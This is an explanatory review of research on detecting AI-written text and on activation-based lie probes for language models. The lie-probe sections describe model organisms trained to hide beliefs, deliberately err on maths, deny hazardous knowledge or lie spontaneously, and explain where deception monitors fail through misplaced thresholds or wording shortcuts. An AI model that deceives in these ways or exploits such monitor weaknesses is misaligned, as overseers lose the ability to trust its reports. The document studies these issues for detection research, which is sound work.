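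With Llama-3-8B for scoring, EchoPrompt had an AUROC of 0.986 on DetectRL's mixture of source models, 0.923 on RealDet and 0.894 on RAID, another collection with many generators. DetectRL's mixture contains GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but also Claude, PaLM-2 and Llama-2, which were not used to choose the introduction. An earlier test called IRM, which also compares an instruction-tuned model with its base version, scored nearly as high on all three datasets. EchoPrompt's advantage was clearer at an FPR of 1%, where it detected 82% of machine texts on average and IRM detected 73%.

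In a harder test on five RAID generators that complete text without acting as a chat assistant, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, the AUROC fell to 0.825. This drop would be expected if the signature comes from instruction tuning, and it suggests that the signature is specific to chat assistants, not shared by all language models. The signature may be a trace of the general style that assistants share, since the introduction cannot restore any particular prompt.

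EchoPrompt's performance also depends on the scoring model. Its average AUROC over five tests was 0.956 with Llama-3-8B but 0.717 with Qwen2.5-3B, even though Bao, Ren and colleagues had used the Qwen model to choose the introduction. They also report F1 at the best threshold for each test set, so it is uncertain how well a threshold set on one group of generators would work on another.

### Matched conditional-response probing

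Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, restore a prompt that fits the individual passage. A small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, first writes a title for the passage. It then processes the passage twice, once after the title and once after only an instruction to complete the text. The method records

- how likely each token is when the title comes first
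- how much the title raises each token's log-probability
- how much attention the model pays to the title at each token (attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input)
- how likely the title is, given the passage.

It divides the passage into segments and computes the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of the first three measurements for each segment. It summarises the fourth once for the whole title. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate machine text.

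The method did especially well on text that a language model had rewritten, polished or expanded. Its average AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.705 for the strongest competitor, a trained detector called RADAR, and 0.682 for Binoculars. However, the method's classifier had been trained on other examples from the same benchmark, an advantage Binoculars did not have.

The title may matter less than the method's name suggests. When Hao and colleagues replaced it with random words, the average F1 fell only from 0.940 to 0.908, and with a title written for a different passage it was 0.907. A fitting title helps a little, but most of the performance must come from something else, such as how predictable the passage is in general.

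Hao and colleagues report no results for a generator missing from the training data, but they did test their method on new languages and subjects. A classifier trained only on Chinese legal text had an average F1 of 0.785 in four other languages, and one trained only on academic research had 0.802 across 20 other subjects. Both scores are well below the 0.958 and 0.916 that the method achieved when it was trained on the languages and subjects in the test, so the classifier learns some things that are specific to its training data. Leaving out one generator at a time, as Pascu and colleagues did for music, would show whether it also learns features specific to the generators in that data.

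## What happens to text detectors when a new language model is released?

A detector trained on text from older language models can miss most of a new model's text until the detector's developers retrain it. It still works well on other new models, especially those that write much like the models in its training data. Probability-based tests that need no training do not seem to stay accurate any longer. But some of the newest language models do very well when asked whether a person or a machine wrote a passage.

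### GPT 5.4 and Pangram

Pangram is a commercial text detector trained on millions of human and AI texts from dozens of subject areas. *Hitting a Moving Target* tested it soon after OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on March 5, 2026. The researchers had GPT 5.4 and several older models each rewrite 100 scientific abstracts from 2010. Pangram correctly classified every human abstract and nearly all of the older models' rewrites, but it flagged only 34% of GPT 5.4's rewrites and classified the other 66% as entirely human.

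With 100 abstracts, the true detection rate could be from about 25% to 44%, which is poor even at the upper end. The human originals were the same for every model, so an unusual subject alone cannot explain the misses.

Pangram's developers ran their own test that month and reported that the detector caught 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text. The researchers do not know why the results differ so much, but they suggest that their texts may have been a different length or that their prompt and abstracts were new to Pangram. Both figures could be right, since Pangram may have failed only on abstracts rewritten by GPT 5.4. It did detect rewritten abstracts from older models and other kinds of text from GPT 5.4.

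In May, Pangram's developers released version 3.3.2, which was significantly more accurate on GPT 5.4's abstracts. The researchers presume the developers had added labelled examples of similar text to the training data. The abstracts must have contained usable traces all along, but the March version had not learned them.

### What a classifier learns

Developers usually build a detector from a pretrained network such as BERT, which converts a passage into a list of numbers. They add a small output layer that turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the whole network until human passages score close to 0 and machine-written ones close to 1. The human examples usually date from before 2022, because few people used chatbots then. For the machine examples, developers ask a language model to rewrite the same texts or answer the same questions, so that the detector cannot use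 the topic to tell the two apart.

Detectors can also use length as a shortcut, because chatbots tend to give longer answers than people. To limit this, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. They trained several kinds of classifier on 36,968 answers from the HC3 dataset, half by people and half by ChatGPT.

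Baidya and colleagues tested two detectors trained on HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. One was a small convolutional network that looks for sequences of two to five words or word pieces, and the other was RoBERTa, a larger pretrained network. On other answers from HC3, the small network had an AUROC of 0.9995 and RoBERTa had 0.9994. On ELI5, a second dataset where the machine answers came from Mistral-7B, the small network's AUROC fell to 0.830 and RoBERTa's to 0.974. Apparently, the short phrases that distinguished ChatGPT's answers were less useful on the second dataset, and RoBERTa had learned something broader.

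A classifier can also learn a signature narrower than a single language model, such as how the model responds to one kind of request. In *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on Wikipedia articles that GPT-4o had written from a title alone relied heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#". Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's responses to simple requests like this, whether for Wikipedia articles, news or reviews, were at most 73.3% accurate on English text that GPT-4o had written for more specific Wikipedia tasks, such as summarising an article. Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's responses to the specific tasks averaged 89.7% accuracy across all the English test sets.

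### Training on one model and testing on another

*Hitting a Moving Target* also trained a separate classifier for each of five language models, using abstracts rewritten by GPT 5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 3.3, Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each classifier caught more than 89% of sentences from the model it was trained on, but often did much worse on other models. For example, the classifier trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of gpt-oss-120b's sentences.

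They repeated the experiment with four older models from the RAID collection. The table gives the share of machine texts that each classifier caught.

| Trained on | GPT-2 | MPT | Llama-chat | MPT-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 97% | 74% | 78% |
| MPT | 85% | 99% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-chat | 55% | 41% | 100% | 90% |
| MPT-chat | 46% | 66% | 97% | 100% |

GPT-2 and MPT only continue a text, while MPT-chat and Llama-chat were trained further to act as chat assistants. Classifiers caught 85% to 97% of texts from a model they had not been trained on if it was of the same type, but only 41% to 78% if it was of the other type. MPT-chat is a further-trained version of MPT, yet a classifier trained on MPT missed more than half of its texts. A classifier trained on Llama-chat, which comes from a different company, caught 90% of them. The signature seems to depend more on chat training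 than on the underlying model. This fits the earlier finding that EchoPrompt works better on chat assistants than on models that only continue a text.

These figures are averages over five runs, and some varied widely between runs. The runs behind the 42% average, for instance, ranged from about 24% to 58%. Some of the misses came from keeping the threshold fixed at 0.5, since classifiers tested on the other, unseen type of model still had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.91.

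The similarity between two models' writing may help predict whether a detector trained on one will work on the other. Among the five newer models, classifiers transferred better between models whose sentences were harder to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.755 across only ten pairs of models. Classifiers also transferred better among five versions of Gemini. GPT 5.5 fit this pattern less well. Its sentences overlapped with those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 on a two-dimensional map of writing styles, but classifiers transferred poorly both from GPT 5.5 to other models and from other models to GPT 5.5.

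Baidya and colleagues found no sign that similarity to ChatGPT helps a detector. Two Qwen models were the closest to ChatGPT but caused some of the largest drops in AUROC. The drops on questions from HC3 were at most 0.085, though, so there was much less variation to explain. The two studies also measured similarity in different ways. For now, a developer would do better to test a detector on a new model than to predict the result from the model's style.

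### New models and new kinds of text

Some classifiers work well on text from models they weren't trained on. Baidya and colleagues tested their ChatGPT-trained classifiers on five other chat models, using 200 answers to HC3 questions per model. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993.

This looks like the opposite of what happened to Pangram, but the tests were very different. The five models have only 1 to 13 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024. All are chat assistants, so they share with ChatGPT the kind of training that mattered most in the RAID experiment. AUROC also doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, whereas Pangram's results depended on the threshold it already had. The result is good evidence that a classifier can learn patterns common to several chat models, but weak evidence about how well it would detect a large new one.

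When Baidya and colleagues switched to questions from ELI5, the AUROC of a classifier based on DeBERTa, another pretrained network, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on the same five models. They conclude that changing the subject area is a bigger problem than changing the language model.

The evidence for this is mixed. A third pretrained network, ELECTRA, kept an AUROC of 0.910 to 0.968 on ELI5. DeBERTa was the weakest of the five pretrained networks even when Baidya and colleagues both trained and tested it on ELI5, so something may have gone wrong in its training. The subject area may not have changed much either. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about 69% of the questions in HC3 come from its own subset called ELI5. The collapse might therefore have more to do with how people prepared the two datasets than with their subjects.

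On ELI5, DeBERTa gave human answers an average score of 0.85 and so misclassified most of them as machine text. RoBERTa had a milder form of the same problem. Its AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers was high, but it gave too many human answers high scores, so its accuracy at a fixed threshold was only 79.7%, compared with 96.8% on HC3.

The RAID experiments in *Hitting a Moving Target* show a similar pattern. Classifiers trained on one kind of text, such as book summaries or news, caught at least 98% of machine texts of another kind but also flagged 76% to 90% of the human ones. Their training data contained much more machine text than human text, which probably increased the false alarms. When only the language model changed, the human texts were still of the kind used in training, and the classifiers flagged just 3% to 12% of them.

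So a new language model mainly causes detectors to miss AI-written text, while a new kind of text can also lead to false accusations. If a university adopts a detector tested on news articles, the detector's unfamiliarity with student essays might be a bigger problem than the latest chatbot.

### Which features carry over

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for linguistic features that might explain why some classifiers transfer and others do not. They collected text from seven language models across six prompt styles and four kinds of writing. They removed obvious giveaways, such as opening with "Certainly!", and trained a separate classifier for each combination.

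For each of 80 features, they compared the gap between human and machine text in the training data with the gap in the test data. To take an invented example, suppose past-tense verbs make up 5% of the words in human text and 2% in the training model's text, a gap of three percentage points. If a new model uses 4%, the gap shrinks to one point. A classifier that treats a low rate of past-tense verbs as a sign of machine writing will then be less able to distinguish the new model's text from human text.

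Changes in the past-tense gap correlated with the accuracy of DeBERTa classifiers across language models at 0.416. For classifiers based on a multilingual version of RoBERTa, the strongest correlation was 0.385, for the pronoun "it". Classifiers trained on text from Qwen or another model, Solar, did poorly on Llama's text, which Xia and colleagues link to differences in these two features.

A correlation of 0.416 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. It also does not prove that the classifiers used past-tense verbs, because models that differ in tense probably differ in other ways too. The two kinds of classifier had different top features even though they trained on the same text, so no single feature is certain to appear in the next model's text and help a detector identify it. A classifier probably learns a mixture of features and works on a new model to the extent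 that the new model's text shares them.

Changing the prompt can change those habits even when the model stays the same. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training text or the test text came from prompts that included three human examples. It fell most when the kind of writing changed, to as low as 57% for classifiers trained on scientific abstracts and tested on news. Xia and colleagues found no single feature that reliably explained this drop after they corrected for the number of features tested.

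### Language models as judges

One can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 15 language models in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*. Every model wrote 1,000 passages and then judged all 15,000 machine passages along with 1,000 human ones. The models judged without examples and had to give a reason for each verdict. The table groups them by approximate release date.

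| Judges | 2023 to early 2024 writers missed | 2024–25 writers missed | 2026 writers missed | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The judge's release date affected accuracy much more than the writer's did. The oldest judges labelled nearly all text as human, while those from 2026 rarely mistook AI text for human text or the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, averaging 99.2%. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only 73.9% accurate on text from Kimi K2.6, though both models are from 2026.

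The 2026 judges still missed about twice as much text from 2026 models as from earlier ones. Text from Claude Opus 4.7 was the hardest to detect. Average accuracy across all the judges was 72.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 80% for Llama 3.3.

Some models judge their own text more accurately than other models' text, and some less. Yuan and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on its own text with its accuracy on text from other models in the same age group. Four judges did significantly better on their own text, three did significantly worse, and the other eight showed no clear difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest accuracy, 94.2%, was on its own text. Baidya and colleagues had concluded from Mistral-7B's poor performance that a model cannot reliably detect its own output, but this larger comparison shows that their conclusion does not hold for models in general.

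The lack of a consistent advantage suggests that the judges do not mainly rely on traces of their own weights. Their explanations point to broader habits of style, often citing regular structure and generic wording as signs of a machine, and specific details as signs of a person. In a sample of 840 verdicts from six judges, GPT-4o's explanations mentioned structure 91.4% of the time when it correctly identified machine text, but only 33.3% of the time when it failed to identify machine text.

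These explanations may be rationalisations that had little to do with the verdict. Judges also interpreted the same evidence differently. DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 passage about medical malpractice as signs of a human author. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the same qualities as predictable transitions and a uniform tone, and correctly classified the passage as machine text.

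The judges therefore seem to use a signature with a wide scope, but it consists of style rather than a step in generating text, such as sampling from a probability distribution. Developers could train that style away, or users could ask for a different one. Yuan and colleagues did not really test this, because all the writers were told to write plain prose, usually 150 to 300 words long, and nobody was trying to fool the judges. The human passages also came from a public benchmark released in 2024, so the newest judges may have seen some of them in training. That could help explain why those judges raised few false alarms, but it would not directly help them catch new machine text.

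### Do untrained tests last longer?

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars do not learn from examples of machine text, so we might expect them to work better on new models than trained classifiers do. The fairest test is to run both kinds of detector on text from the same models, none of which the classifiers were trained on. Three of the studies above allow at least a rough comparison.

*Hitting a Moving Target* reports the clearest failure of an untrained test. The researchers ran Fast-DetectGPT on the five newer models, using 468 human abstracts and 468 rewritten ones for each. It reliably detected whole abstracts by Llama 3.3 but worked poorly on single sentences. On GPT 5.5, its AUROC was below 0.5 even for whole abstracts, meaning it tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than GPT 5.5's versions. The researchers had tried three combinations of models for scoring the text and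 supplying the alternatives, including one with a newer model than those in the original Fast-DetectGPT paper.

Classifiers that had not trained on GPT 5.5 also did poorly on it. But a classifier trained on abstracts written by GPT 5.5 detected more than 89% of the model's sentences. Retraining is an obvious fix for a classifier, whereas someone using Fast-DetectGPT would have to find a scoring model that fits GPT 5.5 better.

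In the study by Baidya and colleagues, most classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers detected Mistral-7B's answers better than untrained perplexity tests did. Four of the five classifiers, all pretrained networks, had AUROCs between 0.949 and 0.974, and the fifth, DeBERTa, had 0.876. The five perplexity tests had AUROCs between 0.897 and 0.931. They lacked the corrections for context that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars make, so a better untrained test might have matched the classifiers.

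The third comparison, by Quaremba and colleagues, includes the trained classifier RADAR and the untrained Binoculars, both older than GPT-4o. Each was more than 93% accurate on simple Wikipedia articles written by GPT-4o. On the more specific editing tasks, these two and two other trained detectors fell to between 47% and 73% accuracy.

None of these comparisons suggests that untrained tests last longer, although they cover only seven language models and a few kinds of text. An untrained test still depends on new models making the same kinds of predictable choices as old ones.

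## Does a lie probe detect lying, or the kind of lie it was trained on?

So far, a lie probe mostly detects the kinds of lie in its training data. Probes can catch most lies when a prompt tells a model to lie, but the same probes do much worse, and sometimes no better than guessing, on models that researchers have trained to hide something. Different kinds of lie seem to share part of their internal signal, so more varied training data can help, but no probe has yet worked on every kind.

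### How a probe learns to spot a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is lying only if it represents the correct answer internally. Unlike everyday usage, this definition does not require an intention to deceive. Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually infer them from what the model says consistently when it has no reason to lie.

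A prompted lie follows an instruction to deceive, a trained lie comes from fine-tuning, and a spontaneous lie occurs without either. If all three leave the same trace in a model's activations, that trace is a process-level signature of lying, and one probe could check for it in all three cases.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train such a probe:

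1. Take a short statement of fact, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the".
2. Feed it to the model twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens of the statement.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which instruction the model received.

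The words are the same in both versions, and the recording stops before the statement turns out to be true or false. The probe therefore has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model. Training produces a list of weights w and a constant b. For a new list of activations h, the score is

w · h + b

and a higher score means that the activations look more like those from the deceptive version. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

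None of the training examples is strictly a lie, because the model did not choose the words and the recorded part contains no assertion. The method assumes that a model instructed to be deceptive is in much the same internal state as one that is actually lying.

### Does a trained liar believe what its label says?

To test a probe, researchers need lies that they can label with confidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that they do not have enough of them. Prompted lies are the easiest to label, because researchers can first check that the model answers the question correctly under a neutral prompt. Even then, a model told to play a role may adopt the character's false belief instead of lying.

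Lie probes are harder to test on model organisms. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence as a reflex. It is not lying in either case, so a probe that doesn't flag the statement is right, but the test will count this as a miss.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. The developers of several families had checked only the models' behaviour. One family performs badly on tests unless given a password, and its developers wrote that the models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming.

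Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. Confessions made up 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with no more than 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

Testing lie probes is also circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already detect, which may leave out the hardest ones.

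Cooney and colleagues dealt with this by training organisms that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models seven hidden behaviours, which produced 13 usable organisms. In one behaviour, the model assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions asked in English. They used a detailed prompt to get each model to act out the behaviour, kept only the transcripts in which the model clearly stated the hidden belief in its reasoning, and then fine-tuned the model on those transcripts without the prompt.

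A model could learn to write such reasoning by rote, so they also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the speaker's gender changes the form of some words. On these tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time in the older Qwen model and 78% in the newer one, compared with 49% for a similar organism from earlier work. Even a firm belief need not produce a score of 100%, because many of the tasks also have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender.

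### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

| Detector | What it examines | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations averaged over the reply | Statements of fact after honest and deceptive instructions |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" | True and false answers about which country a city is in |
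| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated follow-up questions | True and false answers to science questions |
| Chain-of-thought judge | The written reasoning and the reply | None (another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript) |

In some of the Did-You-Lie probe's training examples the model lies and then confesses, and in others it lies and then denies it. The probe therefore can't rely on the model's answer and has to use something in the activations that marks both as lies.

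For the first three detectors, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. They trained these detectors separately for every subject model and every organism, so the results below do not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a lie.

The test of prompted lies covered 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They answered trivia questions under 64 prompts encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying. The two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.84 across the models. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge did very well on most models that reason in writing but scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't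 reason in writing.

The tests of trained lies used questions directly about the hidden behaviour, such as whether the model knew the user's gender, and control questions about things the model was not hiding, such as the user's age. The table gives medians, with prompted lies for comparison.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
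|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. But Cooney and colleagues selected for organisms whose reasoning stated the secret, so a detector that reads the reasoning had a large advantage. The result is weak evidence of how well the judge would detect lies from a model that doesn't write down why it is lying.

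To see how much of the drop comes from the kind of lie and how much from fine-tuning, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model a prompt describing the gender secret. Apollo and the unrelated-questions classifier had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, so fine-tuning probably caused its later drop. This comparison covers only one secret and one model, but it is the study's most direct evidence that a probe can depend on the kind of lie.

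### A misplaced threshold

On trained lies, Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75, well above chance, but a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which is close to chance. The probe tended to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold was wrong for these conversations because it was set using ordinary replies to instructions, which do not resemble a model's answers about its own secrets.

A rough calculation shows how much the threshold matters. If the scores of lies and of honest answers follow two normal curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy for an AUROC of A is

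Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 gives about 0.68. On this estimate, a better threshold could raise Apollo's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.68. For prompted lies, the formula gives 0.83, close to the 0.85 that Apollo actually achieved, so its threshold was about right there. The remaining fall from 0.83 to 0.68 comes from the probe separating lies from honest answers less well.

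The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUROC as Apollo on trained lies, but its balanced accuracy was 0.65, close to the formula's maximum. Its advantage over Apollo therefore seems to come mainly from its threshold, probably because it always scores an answer to the same question, whereas Apollo averages over a reply that could be about anything. An investigator could not easily adjust Apollo's threshold without labelled lies from the suspected model, which they would not have.

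A misplaced threshold can also make a probe look better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies. The probe judges a reply by its average token score, so the threshold should have been the average that only 1% of ordinary replies exceeded. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The original threshold must have been too low, so it would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

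### The same words, true and false

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is the main collection for comparing kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test or fine-tuned versions of them. In one dataset, a prompt tells the model to convince someone of a falsehood about itself. In another, a fine-tuned model hides the user's gender, and in a third, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere.

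Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions perform close to chance on most of these datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested six kinds of probe on four of the datasets, using Mistral Small. Each kind had an average AUROC between 0.41 and 0.48, but a probe trained on half of each dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half. The activations therefore differed between lies and honest replies in ways the original probes had not learned to use, although some of those differences may come from topic or wording.

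Wording can mislead a probe, as in the denials of hazardous knowledge. On these, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at a deeper layer and got an AUROC of 0.94, but at the usual threshold it caught none of the 139 lies.

Almost all of those lies deny knowing the answer, whereas most of the honest replies claim to know it. A rule that flags every denial would have an AUROC of 0.92 without using the model's internal activations. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from the difference between a model's activations when it plays characters who falsely deny knowing something and when it plays honest ones. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

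They then kept only replies with exactly the words "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true. Their three main detectors based on deceptive characters had AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.72, but directions chosen at random reached up to 0.73, perhaps because the lies and the true denials followed different questions.

A more specific detector did better. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after each question and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The resulting direction should respond to whether the model knows the answer, regardless of what it says. On the identical replies, its AUROC was 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral, both above the range of random directions.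 It was only slightly above that range for Qwen and within it for Gemma, though the Gemma test had just 34 lies.

Errors in the labels could also explain some of the poor results on Liars' Bench. In a related dataset, models answer hazardous multiple-choice questions wrongly under pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answers that the benchmark treats as correct for Llama. It disagreed with 34% of these answers where Llama's reply was labelled a lie and 13% where the reply was labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but if it is right in even half of these cases, no lie detector could get a perfect score.

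### Lies that nobody asked for

A deployed model may lie without being told to, so results on spontaneous lies matter more than those on instructed ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on scenarios in which a model knows an awkward fact and a user asks a question that touches on it. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models, but most of the lies came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive. Only 9% of the lies from the 8-billion-parameter model were spontaneous, and 4% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

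At its working threshold, the probe caught 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each lie with a truthful reply to the same scenario. Instructed lies scored higher than the truthful reply in at least 90% of pairs. Spontaneous lies did so in 53% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model and on whether the probe had been trained on the model's own replies. Reporting one AUROC for all lies had hidden the probe's weakness on spontaneous ones, just as pooling results across speech synthesisers can hide failures on the rare ones.

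They do not treat this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle, and many relied on euphemism or omission. In one scenario, explosive devices had passed through a shipping checkpoint, and the reply labelled deceptive stated this in nearly the same words as the truthful one. The probe gave the two replies almost identical scores, which seems reasonable. As the AI company Anthropic points out, a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, and a lie detector assesses only assertions.

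Results are better when the spontaneous lies are clearer. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with a built-in incentive to deceive and used another language model to label the replies. A probe trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.98 on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces, so a probe that can find them can also find the stronger traces of instructed deception.

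However, the 0.89 figure depended on taking the training activations from the end of the prompt, which gave the best result of the options tried. The probes also transferred poorly when they had to classify the type of deception. One trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It classified nearly all the honest replies correctly, so it seems to have labelled much of the deception as honest.

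### One signal or several?

These failures may occur because models have one general signal for lying, but narrow training data leads probes to use something else. Different kinds of lie may instead have different signals, in which case no amount of data will reveal one that covers them all.

Researchers can compare signals by measuring the cosine of the angle between probe directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Luikham compared the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception and found cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Two random directions in the same space would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore shared a substantial part of their signal, though far from all of it.

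*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap in a related experiment. The researchers trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in TruthfulQA, a dataset about popular misconceptions, and HaluEval, a dataset of invented answers. The cosine between the two probes' directions was only 0.08. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The models read answers supplied by the researchers, so these probes detect incorrect answers rather than lies. But a lie probe that relies on a model's representation of what is true would face the same problem.

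Training probes on several datasets together restored much of the lost performance for the five instruction-tuned models but barely helped three small GPT-2 models. On three other question-answering datasets, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Joint training raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models.

A probe trained on several kinds of lie provides evidence of a general signal only if it also detects a kind left out of its training. In an invented example with only two activations, honest replies sit at (0, 0), lies about facts at (2, 0) and lies about secrets at (0, 2). A probe trained only on lies about facts uses just the first activation, so it gives lies about secrets the same score as honest replies. A probe trained on both kinds can add the two activations and detect both, even though they share no signal.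 It would still miss a third kind of lie that changed neither activation.

Cho and colleagues did leave the test dataset out of training, so their result is evidence for some signal shared across datasets. However, they excluded HaluEval from this test, and the remaining datasets may have been more alike. Al Zami and colleagues made a similar comparison with actual lies by Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.73 on the others, while probes trained on all but the test dataset averaged 0.85.

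A more ambitious approach is to find a general direction without using any labelled lies. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then trained probes on only the few directions along which the characters' activations differed most. These probes usually transferred better between datasets than ordinary probes.

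The method was less reliable in the larger study by Al Zami and colleagues. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same kind of probe transferred worse than an ordinary one, but a single direction built from a wider set of characters had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for ordinary probes. That direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.45, below both chance and the ordinary probes.

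Even the success on Llama may not come from detecting lying. When Al Zami and colleagues left out the denials of hazardous knowledge, the best direction came from comparing flatterers with blunt critics, none of whom were deceptive characters. That direction seems to reflect a general manner of speaking that often accompanies lies.

Mahadik and Skapars also summarise an intermediate view, the truthfulness spectrum, in which some directions apply to many subjects and others to only one. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. A single general signal would not easily explain the cosine of 0.08 or the failures on identical denials, and entirely separate signals would not explain the transfer to datasets left out of training. But most of these tests did not control for wording, so it is still uncertain how much of the shared part concerns lying.

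### The case for targeted probes

If the signals differ, a developer could train a separate probe for each kind of lie that matters. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of token. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other choices explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

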